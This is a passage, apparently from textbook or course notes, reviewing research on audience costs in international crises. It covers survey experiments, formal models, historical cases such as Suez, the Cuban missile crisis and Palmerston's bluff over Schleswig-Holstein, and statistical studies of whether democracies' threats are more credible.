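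The president lost support both for backing out and for backing in, but lost more for backing out. Concern about whether other countries would believe future American promises helped explain both penalties. These results are good evidence that people care about consistency, but the effect may not be stable. When other researchers repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021, they again found a penalty for backing out but none for backing in. Perhaps Americans had come to judge broken promises of peace differently, or perhaps consistency had always mattered less than the original result suggested.

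### Retreating with an explanation

Real presidents rarely back down without explaining why. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), found that voters punish a president considerably less for backing down if the president says that new information has changed the situation.

In Levy and colleagues' experiment, two groups read that the president cited new information to explain the reversal. This explanation reduced the punishment for both kinds of reversal, and more for backing out than for backing in. Respondents even rewarded the president who abandoned a threat for this reason.

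A leader who can escape the penalty with a few sentences of explanation is not strongly committed to her threat. A foreign government will also know that the excuse is available, so it has less reason to believe her. But the excuse has to be plausible, and the respondents had no opposition party telling them that the new information was a pretence. If a president has threatened to defend a city and the enemy's tanks are already in the main square, she may have little new information to cite. Excuses are easier to make when the threat depends on secret assessments. A president who has threatened a foreign AI project could announce that the intelligence agencies now think it less advanced than they had feared, and few voters could contradict her.

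### Retreating compared with fighting

Once a rival has ignored a threat, the president has to choose between fighting and retreating, so she needs to compare the support she would have after each. The gap between retreating and staying out is only part of that comparison. If retreating would lose her 16 points of approval relative to staying out, and fighting would lose her 25, her voters give her a reason to retreat.

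In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) argued that Tomz's experiment had shown that voters punish retreat but had not compared this punishment with the political cost of going to war. Without that comparison, it was unclear whether a democratic leader's threats should be believed. Trager and Vavreck ran two large survey experiments on representative samples and measured approval of the president after every possible outcome of the crisis, including war. They also varied the president's language and the cues respondents got from political parties, because a voter's view of a war may depend on the president's party.

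The seven-country data allow the same comparison for the invasion story. Without a threat, a leader's domestic incentive to fight is F − S, the approval she would gain by fighting instead of staying out. After a threat it is F − R. The threat has added the difference between them, which is S − R, the audience cost. (This assumes that voters judge a war in the same way whether or not the leader threatened it first.)

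In Germany, a chancellor who fought would be 0.50 points less popular than one who stayed out. After making a threat, she would be 0.42 points more popular if she fought than if she retreated. The threat turns a domestic reason to stay out into a reason to fight, and the same happens in Israel, though by a smaller margin. Nigeria has a smaller audience cost than either, yet its leader is under far more pressure to carry out a threat, because Nigerians favoured intervention from the start. Even without a threat, their leader would be 1.44 points more popular for fighting than for staying out. After a threat, fighting would make the leader 1.96 points more popular than retreating. A foreign government trying to predict what a leader will do needs to know this total difference between fighting and retreating, because the audience cost measures only how much the threat added to it.

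The total can easily change, because F depends on the war. The respondents judged a decision to send troops against an unnamed invader, whereas American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties mounted. In the 2023 American sample, a war that went badly enough to reduce the president's approval by 1.02 points would eliminate her advantage from fighting. A conflict with a nuclear power might do that quickly. Wars also often begin with a surge of support for the leader, and a president thinking about the next few months may give too much weight to it. Her incentive when she decides depends on the war she expects, and public approval is only one of the things she has to weigh.

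### Why would voters punish a retreat at all?

Sensible voters may have no reason to behave as the experiments suggest. By the time they can punish the leader, the threat has already failed. If war would have been worse than retreat, she made the better choice, and removing her won't undo the harm to the country's reputation. Forward-looking voters will remove her only if they expect a replacement to do better. Theorists have therefore asked what a retreat might reveal about a leader, and what the country might gain by replacing her.

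Alastair Smith, in *International Crises and Domestic Politics* (1998), proposed that voters use foreign crises to judge leaders' competence. Suppose half of all politicians are good at judging crises and have to abandon 10 per cent of their threats, while the other half are bad at it and have to abandon 30 per cent. Among leaders who have just backed down, bad judges outnumber good ones by three to one, so such a leader has only a 25 per cent chance of being a good judge. An opponent with no record still has a 50 per cent chance. Voters therefore have a reason to prefer the opponent even if they don't care about honour or consistency.

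This theory can explain the results on new information. If something happened that nobody could have foreseen, leaders with good and bad judgment would have had to retreat equally often, so voters learn nothing about the leader from the retreat. But Levy and colleagues found that beliefs about the president's competence explained only a limited and uneven part of the penalty in their data, while worries about the credibility of future promises explained more. Neither finding is decisive, because people who think a leader has damaged the country's credibility may think her incompetent for that reason, and it is hard to tell from a survey which thought came first.

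Under the reputational theory, a country gains when other governments believe its threats, so its citizens have a reason to be upset when a leader squanders that belief. But this doesn't explain why they would remove her afterwards. In *Honest Threats* (2002), Alexandra Guisinger and Smith tried to fill this gap by suggesting that foreign governments may attach the reputation to the leader personally. A new leader then starts with a clean record, so voters can restore the country's credibility by dismissing the old one. If foreign governments instead hold the whole country responsible for its broken threats, replacing the leader doesn't restore its credibility, and voters no longer have this reason to do it.

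In other theories, voters use the penalty to control their leaders. Citizens usually know less than their leader about whether a policy is any good. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) models citizens who want to punish leaders for policies they would have rejected if they had known as much as the leader did. They can learn about the policy from the government and the opposition, who both have reasons to mislead them, or from the media, which may be inaccurate or biased. Audience costs arise from this process, so their size depends on how well these sources inform citizens. If the public hears only the government's account of a crisis, it may never learn that the leader did anything it would want to punish.

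Scott Ashworth and Kristopher Ramsay asked what rule voters would choose if they could decide before a crisis how to treat a leader afterwards. A rule that punishes retreat strengthens the leader's bargaining position, but it also means that she will sometimes fight when the voters would rather she didn't. It can be the best rule for them when the bargaining advantage outweighs the extra risk of war, but it is a poor one when the penalty is too small to sway the rival. It is also somewhat hard to believe that an electorate could follow such a rule, because each voter is free to forget it once the crisis is over.

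*A Behavioral Foundation for Audience Costs*, by Acharya and Grillo, models less calculating voters, who compare what they get with what they expected. If a leader's threat persuades them that they have a 60 per cent chance of winning something worth 10, they come to expect 6, and they feel a loss when she backs down, even though they never had it. The same reasoning can make retreat popular. If the confrontation has convinced voters that a terrible war is coming, backing down leaves them better off than they feared. Whether a leader loses support by retreating therefore depends on what voters expected just beforehand, and a frightening crisis between nuclear powers could leave them expecting very little.

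These motives can all be present in one electorate, and each gives a leader a different way to avoid punishment. She can answer doubts about her competence with a good explanation. If voters worry about the country's reputation, she may need to show that foreign governments still take the country seriously. Disappointed voters might accept a smaller gain that she can present as a success.

### From disapproval to lost office

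The obvious objection to all these experiments is that they measure what people say in a survey. Respondents read a few sentences that tell them little about the president except the broken threat, then immediately give an opinion that has no consequences for them. In an election, they would also be thinking about prices, taxes and the other candidate, and the threat might be two years old. Fearon's theory depends on leaders suffering a real political loss, but 16 per cent more people could disapprove in a survey without any of them changing their vote.

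Random assignment answers part of the objection. If people are too quick to criticise imaginary presidents, this should affect both groups equally and cancel out when we compare them. But the story probably also exaggerates the difference between the groups, because everybody in the experiment notices the threat and learns that it was empty, while many people in ordinary life would notice neither.

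Approval also helps a president between elections. Tomz could cite Brandice Canes-Wrone and Scott de Marchi's *Presidential Approval and Legislative Success* (2002), which found that popular presidents get more of their programme through Congress on certain kinds of issue. A fall in approval can therefore weaken even a president who won't run again. Even a small effect on votes can matter. If a tenth of a 16-point rise in disapproval turned into lost votes, the president would lose 1.6 per cent of the electorate, which is enough to decide a close election but not to overturn a landslide.

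In his later paper on the foundations of audience costs, Tomz lists three requirements: citizens must disapprove of empty threats, leaders must expect that disapproval, and political institutions must give citizens some way to punish leaders. Expectations are especially important because a threat constrains a president through what she believes will happen to her if she backs down. If she and her advisers are convinced that voters despise empty threats, she will be reluctant to retreat even if voters would soon have forgotten the matter. A president who is confident that she can talk her way out of any embarrassment will feel free to bluff, even if voters would in fact punish her. Surveys of voters cannot show which of these beliefs a president holds.

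## Do past crises show leaders bound by their public threats?

Minutes, letters and tape recordings from past crises sometimes show what leaders expected from their voters, and since the mid-twentieth century pollsters have often surveyed the public during crises. Two studies, published in 2011 and 2012, searched such records for evidence of audience costs in some of the best-known confrontations of the past 150 years and found very little. Defenders of the theory replied that the critics had misunderstood its predictions and had even supplied some evidence for it.

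### What a case has to show

Suppose the president downstream of the dam makes her televised threat and the upstream government leaves the gates open. This outcome fits the theory, but the upstream government may have been afraid of her air force all along. To attribute the outcome to audience costs, a historian would need evidence that her threat was clear enough for voters to hold her to it, that she expected them to punish a retreat, and that the upstream government knew she faced this punishment and kept the gates open because of it.

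Voters who punish a leader for backing down may do so simply because they wanted the attack all along. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, therefore looked for a public that opposed military action before the threat and then punished its leader for not taking it. They found no clear case of this "smoking gun", so called because disagreement over the policy could not explain the punishment.

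That matters less than it might seem, because leaders seldom threaten wars that their voters oppose. Snyder and Borghard therefore also examined crises in which the public was divided or already wanted a tough policy, and used polls, speeches and newspapers to try to work out what people were angry about.

### Suez, Tehran and Cuba

They surveyed crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They used a standard catalogue to sort the American crises by how clear the threat was, whether the government backed it with a show of force, and how the crisis ended. They surveyed the crises of other democracies less formally. They then closely studied the crises that should suit the theory best, either because a government had issued a clear ultimatum or because people at the time worried about national honour and the political danger of retreat. The United States took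 part in 54 of the crises, more than twice as many as any other democracy. This could bias the results, because other governments may believe threats from so strong a country even if its voters wouldn't punish a leader for backing down.

Snyder and Borghard concluded that audience costs have at most a very small effect, and gave four reasons. Leaders avoid threats that would bind them. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. Voters also care about national honour, but a humiliation damages it with or without an earlier threat. Finally, authoritarian governments do not interpret democratic politics as the theory requires.

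The claim that leaders avoid binding threats rests partly on Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's 1970s study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threat that committed a government that was not already committed. Leaders usually warned of "grave consequences" without specifying them. A precise threat is more credible, but a leader also wants to learn how determined the other side is before she decides whether what is at stake is worth a war. A vague warning lets her find out and still withdraw. If the rival defies her, she can say that she meant a different kind of action, or that a boycott or a larger defence budget was the response she had promised.

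The Suez crisis of 1956 involved the clearest ultimatum they found. In July the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the canal, which a British- and French-owned company ran. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt. They then gave both armies twelve hours to pull back ten miles from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. If either side refused, they would intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary to secure compliance". Nasser refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and a small force landed at the northern end of the canal. The American government then threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars while the pound was already in trouble, and on 6 November Britain and France stopped fighting and began to withdraw.

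The British public did not turn against the prime minister, Anthony Eden. In September, 49 per cent had opposed an ultimatum to Egypt backed by troops, and 34 per cent had favoured it. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with how Eden had handled the situation. In December, 53 per cent thought stopping had been right, while 34 per cent thought the operation should have continued. Labour attacked him for using force, and a small group of Conservatives attacked him for giving up too soon, but Snyder and Borghard found little complaint from either side that he had broken his word. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, though some in his party may have encouraged him to go. The Conservatives won a larger majority in 1959.

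These figures are good evidence that the retreat did not ruin the government, but weaker evidence that the audience cost was zero. Measuring that cost requires knowing how much support Eden would have had if he had never issued the ultimatum, which no poll could show. In August, 59 per cent had approved of the government's handling of the dispute, so Eden may have lost some support, although the pollsters had worded the question differently. One could also argue that Britain partly carried out its threat. Snyder and Borghard answer that nobody in Britain claimed the half-hearted operation had fulfilled the threat, and that in Tomz's experiment a limited use of force increased the penalty for backing down.

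The Egyptian evidence is harder to reconcile with the theory. Nasser's adviser Mohammed Heikal recalled that Nasser had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but changed his mind after seeing films of a huge anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square. Nasser paid attention to Eden's voters, but he concluded that they would make it harder for Eden to fight.

Jimmy Carter, unlike Eden, lost a great deal of support. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In April 1980 Carter announced that if new sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was "some sort of military action". A rescue mission failed a week later, no further attack followed, and in November he lost the election to Ronald Reagan. But in January, three months before this threat, 58 per cent of Americans already thought he should have taken stronger action,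 and their impatience helped push him into making the threat. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaint that his actions fell short of his words, but pollsters never asked about this, so some voters may have minded without anyone recording it.

The Cuban missile crisis comes closer to showing a president constrained by his own words. On 4 September 1962 John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, which it did. At a meeting with his advisers on 16 October, he joked that he should have said the month before that "we don't care". But because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, considered the missiles more of a domestic political problem than a military one. But McNamara noted that the administration had promised to act without saying how, so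 surveillance and a naval blockade might be enough to keep the promise.

Kennedy evidently felt some pressure to honour his warning, but it is hard to separate from the pressure that led him to issue it. Even before the news of the missiles, 70 per cent of Americans wanted tougher measures against Cuba. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that the administration had issued the warning because domestic politics required it. Kennedy may also have been thinking of how the Soviet Union and America's allies would react if he did nothing.

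Whatever Kennedy feared did not deter the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, from putting missiles in Cuba. Andrei Gromyko, his foreign minister, had told him beforehand that doing so would "cause a political explosion" in the United States. Snyder and Borghard doubt that Kennedy's accountability to voters had much to do with Khrushchev's later decision to remove the missiles.

### Great-power crises from 1875 to 1962

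Marc Trachtenberg, a historian at the University of California, Los Angeles, covered a longer period in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). He chose crises between great powers that ended without war and in which at least one of the powers was a democracy, according to *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of course notes that quotes his article. His dozen or so cases run from a war scare between France and Germany in 1875 to the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. In each, he asked whether the other side understood that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down.

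Trachtenberg argues that Benjamin Disraeli did not need voters to hold him to his public stand against Russia in the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78. Russia had gone to war with the Ottoman Empire, and Disraeli's government in London feared that the Russians would dominate the region. British ministers openly showed that they were willing to fight, and Russia eventually accepted less than it had won. In Trachtenberg's view, Disraeli was prepared to go to war anyway if the terms were not satisfactory. Disraeli also had not told voters which terms would be satisfactory, so there was, Trachtenberg wrote, "no precise commitment that Disraeli could be blamed for not honoring". If Russia had offered slightly less, he could have accepted it and claimed success.

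Unlike Disraeli, who may not have planned his vagueness, Dwight Eisenhower was vague on purpose. In 1954 and 1955 Communist China was shelling Quemoy and Matsu, small islands near its coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. As Snyder and Borghard tell it, Eisenhower hedged his public threats to win over Americans who feared a war. Later he decided that a stronger signal to China was more important, and said that the United States would use tactical atomic weapons to defend the islands "just as you would use a bullet". This caused such an outcry at home and abroad that he changed course again and sent an admiral to propose that the Nationalists withdraw their troops. China still backed down eventually. The protesters objected to the threat itself, before anyone could accuse Eisenhower of failing to carry it out, so he was facing a belligerence cost, which vague language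 had helped him avoid.

In 1898 a French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, which Britain was determined to keep for itself. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the two governments' correspondence, apparently hoping that the facts would calm an overexcited public. Instead they provoked many fierce speeches, and he could no longer offer even minor concessions. France gave way. Public opinion did bind Salisbury, but Trachtenberg doubts that he had tried to put himself in that position. Snyder and Borghard add that the British public was already furious about the French advance before Salisbury published anything.

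Trachtenberg did find a minister who deliberately stirred up his own public. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who ran Germany's foreign policy, encouraged nationalist feeling to strengthen his bargaining position against France. He then settled for much less than German nationalists wanted, and his government suffered heavy political damage. On the other side, the British minister David Lloyd George gave a public speech that strongly influenced the outcome. Trachtenberg thinks the speech was meant simply to warn Germany that Britain would fight if the Germans demanded too much, not to make it impossible for British ministers to back down.

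### Does avoiding a commitment show fear of breaking it?

The journal *Security Studies*, which had published Trachtenberg's article, held a symposium titled *Do audience costs exist?* (2012). In one reply, *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) argued that some of Trachtenberg's best evidence supports the theory, because leaders who take such care to keep their threats vague must believe that clear threats would bind them.

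Slantchev also thinks this evidence is hard to reconcile with Trachtenberg's claim that opponents ignore public commitments. If a clear threat binds the leader who makes it, her opponents must be remarkably obtuse to keep missing this. If it doesn't bind her, she has no reason to avoid making it.

The argument about avoidance shows that leaders expect some penalty, but not that they expect a large one. Vague wording usually has little downside for a leader, so she will choose it to avoid even a small embarrassment. She will fight only if the penalty for backing down outweighs everything she fears from a war. In the first section's example, an American president would strike a Chinese AI project only if that penalty exceeded 20, but would choose vaguer words to avoid a penalty of 1.

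Leaders also have other reasons to be vague. Slantchev acknowledges that a blunt threat can provoke the opponent into attacking, or make it harder for him to back down in front of his own public. The contradiction Slantchev sees in Trachtenberg's position largely disappears if leaders know more about their own politics than foreigners do. A prime minister may know that his party would turn on him, while an ambassador from a country without elections sees only a noisy press.

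Slantchev's other main objection is that Trachtenberg tested a prediction that Fearon's model does not make. The model assumes that the penalty for retreat grows, that a leader has no other way to coerce her opponent, and that threatening him does not make it harder for him to concede. It assumes nothing about democracy. Fearon suggested that democracies generate larger penalties, but only as a "plausible working hypothesis", so a democratic leader who is not bound by her threats is evidence against that hypothesis but not against the model.

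Some of Trachtenberg's cases also fall outside the model's scope. The audience cost mechanism works by making war more likely, but during the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, for example, neither side wanted to risk a war. Slantchev uses Salisbury's experience to show that leaders cannot always escape public opinion, but he does not think that Fashoda supports the theory, because France gave way to British military moves rather than public speeches. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, he finds the penalty that the theory assumes, since Kiderlen's government suffered for retreating. This case only partly helps him, because the large penalty did not stop the government from retreating.

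Slantchev is more persuasive about Trachtenberg's evidence on what opponents believed. Trachtenberg argues that British opinion did not impress the Russians in 1878, and cites their ambassador in London, who advised his government not to be provoked by it. But an ambassador can give that advice and still think that Disraeli would find it hard to compromise. For 1962, Trachtenberg discounts Gromyko's warning about American opinion because Khrushchev took no interest in it. Slantchev objects that Trachtenberg accepts one adviser's view as evidence but dismisses the other's.

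### Two readings of the war between India and China

Snyder and Borghard considered the 1962 war between India and China one of the most promising cases for the theory. The two countries disagreed about a remote mountain border. In September 1959, Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published their diplomatic correspondence, and Indians who had known nothing of the dispute were outraged at China. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that if he gave up the territory, "I shall no longer be Prime Minister of India." India moved troops forward into the disputed area, and in October 1962 China attacked and drove them out.

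In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, a longer draft of his reply, Slantchev argues that this case shows the theory's mechanism at work. In his account, publicity made it impossible for Nehru to concede, and the Chinese attacked because they recognised that he had committed himself. Snyder and Borghard disagree with almost every step. They argue that Indians opposed concessions because they thought China was an aggressor, and would have opposed them even if Nehru had not staked his reputation. They add that Nehru had favoured a hard line throughout, that as the founder of independent India he was too secure to fear losing office, and that both he and the public mistakenly expected India to win.

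Part of this disagreement is about the Chinese leadership's reasoning, which is uncertain. Some scholars think Mao Zedong did not understand how public opinion could restrict the Indian government. Others think he expected India to attack but was confident that China would win.

The rest is about what "audience cost" means. Snyder and Borghard look for evidence that leaders are punished for the broken threat itself, which is close to what survey researchers call an inconsistency cost. Slantchev suggests that a leader can also raise the political penalty for retreating by persuading the public that firmness is necessary. If she later gives way, voters punish her for abandoning a policy they have come to believe in.

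This kind of punishment counts as an audience cost if we compare retreating with never having made the threat, because voters would have been less hawkish if the leader had kept quiet. It can also bind her just as tightly, since she wants to stay in office whatever her voters' reason for removing her. Fearon's model requires the penalty to grow as a crisis goes on, and Slantchev says he knows of no other explanation for why it would. But this kind of punishment is much harder to identify in a historical case. Indians had several reasons to be angry with China, and a historian has to estimate how much of the anger came from Nehru's decision to publish.

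### What evidence could count against the theory?

The selection effect that Schultz described makes the theory even harder to refute, because an absence of punished leaders may mean that the penalty is working. By Slantchev's argument about vagueness, the same may be true when leaders avoid clear threats. If voters do punish a leader who backs down, that confirms the theory directly. This evidence is therefore a weak test, since it would support the theory whether or not leaders were punished.

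Snyder and Borghard accept that selection matters but think the argument goes too far. A penalty can impress an opponent only if the leader runs some risk of incurring it, and leaders do sometimes back down. The retreats they did not foresee are the most informative. Selection hides severe penalties because careful leaders foresee them and avoid making public threats, but a leader who badly misjudges the situation may have to retreat even if the penalty is severe. Eden seems to have been such a leader. The Americans had warned him that they would not support force against Nasser, but he apparently did not expect them to threaten Britain's finances.

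Severe penalties for backing down should make retreats from clear threats rare and damaging, while without penalties retreats should be more common and do little harm. Snyder and Borghard's survey fits neither description very well, because clear bluffs were rare but the best example of one went largely unpunished. They argue that leaders avoid bluffing because it is bad policy, whatever voters think of it, since a leader whose bluff fails has to choose between an unwanted war and a public defeat. But there are few cases, and much of the argument depends on Suez.

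The archives of the threatened governments would provide a more direct test. Snyder and Borghard say a convincing case would at least show that the target looked into the attitudes of the threatening leader's public, estimated how likely that public was to punish a retreat, and considered whether the leader felt vulnerable. If the files of many governments contained detailed studies of the enemy's army but nothing about its voters, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

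Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the critics' ambivalence about audience costs. But they think process tracing, the step-by-step reconstruction of how a decision was made, is much less effective for detecting them than Trachtenberg and others believe. One difficulty is that the leaders most constrained by their threats may leave the least evidence. A president who knows that retreat would end her career may never discuss retreating with her advisers, so the minutes would look the same as if she had never thought of the danger.

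Another approach is to infer the penalty from how countries behave across many disputes. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates a separate audience cost for each country by fitting a model of crises to the record of past disputes. The estimates imply that a larger penalty encourages a country to start disputes, because it can expect to stand firm and make its opponent back down, but also discourages others from starting disputes with it. The estimates depend on the model, so they show only how large the penalties would have to be if governments behaved as it assumes.

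### Palmerston and the Danish duchies

Unlike the other cases, the Schleswig-Holstein crisis of 1863–64 had a clear threat, an undeniable retreat and a formal vote to condemn it. The king of Denmark also ruled Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies with large German-speaking populations. A treaty of 1852 forbade him to absorb Schleswig into Denmark. When he changed the status of the duchies in March 1863, the German states protested and seemed likely to intervene. In July the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told the House of Commons that if anyone attacked Denmark's rights and independence, "it would not be Denmark alone with which they would have to contend." The newspapers printed his warning the next day.

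Palmerston was bluffing. Britain could not fight Prussia and Austria on land without an ally, and he had not secured the support of either France or his own cabinet. He seems to have been confident that the warning would be enough. Opposition soon appeared, much of it within his own party. Queen Victoria, who sympathised with the Germans, used her allies in the cabinet to soften the government's messages and assured foreign monarchs that Britain wanted peace. In late January 1864 Palmerston tried to send a naval squadron to Copenhagen, but the cabinet overruled him. On 1 February Prussian and Austrian troops entered Schleswig, and Britain took no military action.

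The Prussian leader, Otto von Bismarck, followed the quarrel in London closely. Later in February his troops crossed into Denmark proper, and the British and French governments discussed a joint naval response. Bismarck said that Prussia would have to halt if France joined the other great powers in opposing it. He went back to his more aggressive policy after the Queen objected to naval action, Palmerston put the plan on hold and France lost interest. Bismarck didn't believe the threat because he understood British domestic politics well.

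In July 1864 Disraeli, then in opposition, asked the House of Commons to censure the government. The motion failed by 313 votes to 295, but the House of Lords passed a similar one by 177 to 168. Many speakers complained about the gap between what the government had said and what it had done. Lord Robert Cecil, who as Lord Salisbury would be prime minister during the Fashoda crisis, said that if the government did not intend to carry out its threats, "we must abstain from the luxury of indulging in them." Even some members who had opposed going to war thought the episode had damaged the country's honour.

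These members disliked the broken threat without wanting the war, so their complaint comes close to the clear evidence of audience costs that Snyder and Borghard could not find in crises since 1945. But the Liberals among them still voted to save Palmerston's government. Party loyalty decided many votes, and critics attacked his incompetence in making threats without allies as well as his failure to carry them out. The public remained fond of him. His party won about 60 per cent of the vote in the 1865 general election, and he stayed in office until he died that October.

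The case therefore supports the assumption that political audiences dislike empty threats, but not that this makes threats credible. Palmerston apparently did not consider the penalty when he spoke, so it could not have made him more willing to fight. Bismarck had no reason to expect the penalty to make Palmerston more willing later, because his cabinet colleagues, who were best placed to punish him in the short run, were trying to stop him from fighting.

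What happened next is some of the best historical evidence for the selection effect. Lord Russell, Palmerston's foreign secretary, had been even keener than Palmerston to threaten Prussia, but he became far more cautious after succeeding him as prime minister. When Prussia and Austria were on the brink of war with each other in 1866, Russell's foreign secretary refused to use "the language of menace which might entail the necessity of action". A historian who looked only at Britain after 1865 would find few empty threats and few punished leaders, and might wrongly conclude that British politicians had never risked punishment for making empty threats.

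### Disputed facts and disputed predictions

New documents could resolve some of these disagreements. Chinese records might show whether Mao's government thought Nehru had lost the freedom to compromise, and Russian papers from 1878 might show how seriously ministers took British opinion. Historians can only estimate how much support Eden or Palmerston would have kept if he had never made his threat, though that is also a question of fact.

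Supporters and critics of the theory would need to agree on what it predicts before they consulted the archives. No document can settle whether vagueness counts for or against the theory, whether the leader must have intended to tie her hands, or whether a public mood she helped to create is part of the audience cost. Slantchev argues that if a leader's penalty for retreat becomes large enough, she is committed, whatever produced the penalty and whatever kind of government she leads. One can accept this and still doubt that it happens often. Slantchev has described audience costs and reputation as levers that leaders "barely have access to in practice", and he agrees with Trachtenberg that public threats are not necessarily an effective way to conduct foreign policy.

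## Do democracies' threats succeed more often, and do their targets notice the penalty?

If democratic leaders lose more by backing down, as Fearon suggested, foreign governments should resist their threats less often. Researchers can check this prediction against records of many hundreds of disputes without knowing what any particular leader feared. They can't observe the penalty for backing down, so most have used a country's type of government as a stand-in. They assume that elected leaders face larger audience costs than dictators, and compare how targets respond to threats from each.

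### Two opposite effects of elections

Voters can punish a leader for a bad war as well as for an empty threat, which makes it harder to compare democracies' threats with those of other governments. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that republics would be cautious about war because the people who suffer from it have some say in the decision. A foreign government that accepts this argument has reason to doubt a democracy's threats.

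The two effects can cancel out. In the earlier example of an American threat against a Chinese AI project, the president's payoff from striking was spread evenly between −10 and 2, and she struck if backing down would be worse for her. A dictator with the same range of payoffs and an audience cost of 1 would carry out his threat 25 per cent of the time. Suppose elections raise the president's audience cost to 4 but also make war 3 points worse for her, so that her payoff from striking lies between −13 and −1. She would also strike 25 per cent of the time. A statistician would find no democratic advantage, even though the higher audience cost made her more likely to strike than she would otherwise have been.

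Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, tests whether elections mainly make leaders afraid of war or mainly help them show that they are serious. Counting wars doesn't settle the matter, because both ideas became popular as explanations of why democracies rarely fight one another. But they make opposite predictions about the targets of threats, who should resist democracies more often if the first effect is stronger and less often if the second is.

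### Results from the dispute records

Both early studies supported the democratic advantage. Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, combined data on militarised disputes with data on countries' political institutions and national capabilities, and examined which side was more likely to succeed. They concluded that the results strongly supported Fearon's model, except that relative capabilities also affected the outcome. Fearon had concluded that the visible balance of power has no direct effect once a crisis has begun.

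Schultz used 1,654 disputes between 1816 and 1980 from the Militarized Interstate Dispute data, a standard catalogue of cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The side that acted first was the challenger. He counted the target as resisting if it took any military action in return, including a threat. He classed a state as democratic if it scored above 6 on a scale from −10 to 10. He also controlled for other influences on the target, such as whether the two states were neighbours, allies or major powers, and whether the challenger wanted territory, a change of policy or a new government.

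Outside the two world wars, targets were less likely to respond with military action if the challenger was a democracy. Schultz estimates a relative reduction of almost 25 per cent, about the same as the effect of facing a major power instead of a minor one. His estimates imply that when two neighbouring minor powers without an alliance quarrel over a policy, a non-democratic target responds with military action about 43 per cent of the time if the challenger is not a democracy and about 34 per cent if it is. The target's own type of government made no detectable difference.

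The result depends on leaving out the world wars. When the 250 disputes from those years are included, the estimated effect falls by more than half and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Schultz had a reason to treat them separately, since targets responded with military action in 41 per cent of the wartime cases and 62 per cent of the others. But he could not explain the difference by the fact alone that many of the states were already at war.

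Democracies might also choose opponents who are unlikely to resist, or have fewer quarrels over land, which targets are especially ready to defend. Schultz's controls deal with part of this problem by separating territorial demands from policy demands. He also partially tested whether democracies pick easy targets, and tentatively ruled it out.

Even if the democratic advantage is real, audience costs need not be the reason for it. Schultz argued in earlier work that opposition parties make democratic threats more informative. If the opposition supports a threat, a foreign government learns that the leader has backing for a war, and if the opposition attacks it, she can't easily hide how weak her support is. She may avoid bluffing because she expects the opposition to expose her, even if voters wouldn't mind her backing down later. The press can have a similar effect by reporting on military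 preparations and public opinion. Schultz's test measures whether targets take democratic threats more seriously, but it doesn't separate these explanations.

Potter and Baum argue that audience costs depend on the opposition and the press. Using data on military disputes over 35 years, they find that voters need both a robust opposition and effective, widespread media to learn of foreign policy blunders. A leader whose country lacks one or the other can abandon a threat with little fear of punishment. If they are right, a study that groups all democracies together mixes countries with large audience costs and countries with almost none.

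### Were they really threats?

Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the evidence that democracies' threats succeed more often and found it weak. They argued that the most commonly used data sets contain few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. For example, the data may list a country as the challenger in a dispute because its navy seized a foreign fishing boat, even though its government made no threat or demand.

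They also objected that earlier studies judged a threat's success by whether the target resisted, rather than whether it complied. Suppose the downstream president sends aircraft along the border and demands that her neighbour open the dam. If the neighbour ignores the aircraft and keeps the gates closed, the demand has failed, but Schultz's measure records no resistance. The measure does record resistance if the neighbour puts its army on alert, even if it opens the gates a week later as demanded.

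Schultz anticipated some of these complaints. He acknowledged that a target which takes no military action may still have responded in another way, but considered military action a plausible sign that the target doubted the challenge. He also reported that challengers made no demand for change in about 27 per cent of cases, and that dropping these cases did not affect his results. This partly answers the complaint about fishing boats, though a government can make a demand without threatening force. The complaint about success remains unanswered because his data don't record whether the target complied.

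Downes and Sechser therefore turned to the Militarized Compellent Threats data, Sechser's earlier list of just over 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each case, a state demanded that its target change something and backed the demand with a threat of force, and the data record whether the target complied. In this list, democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states.

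This measure fits Fearon's hypothesis better, but it covers fewer cases, so a modest democratic advantage is hard to detect. If, say, 50 of 200 threats came from democracies and about 40 per cent of all threats succeeded, the success rates of democracies and other states would have to differ by roughly 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Schultz's estimates imply a difference of less than 10 points in how often targets resist. The newer result is therefore strong evidence against a large democratic advantage, but not against one as small as Schultz's estimates imply.

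A defender of Fearon could also say that leaders will demand more when they are confident their threats will be believed. A president may therefore make larger demands than a dictator would, and her threats could fail as often as his even if the same threat would be more believable coming from her. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since equal success rates would no longer count against it. The list also covers only compellence. A warning meant to stop a rival from starting an AI project would be deterrence, and if it worked there might be no dispute to record.

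### Estimating the penalty from behaviour

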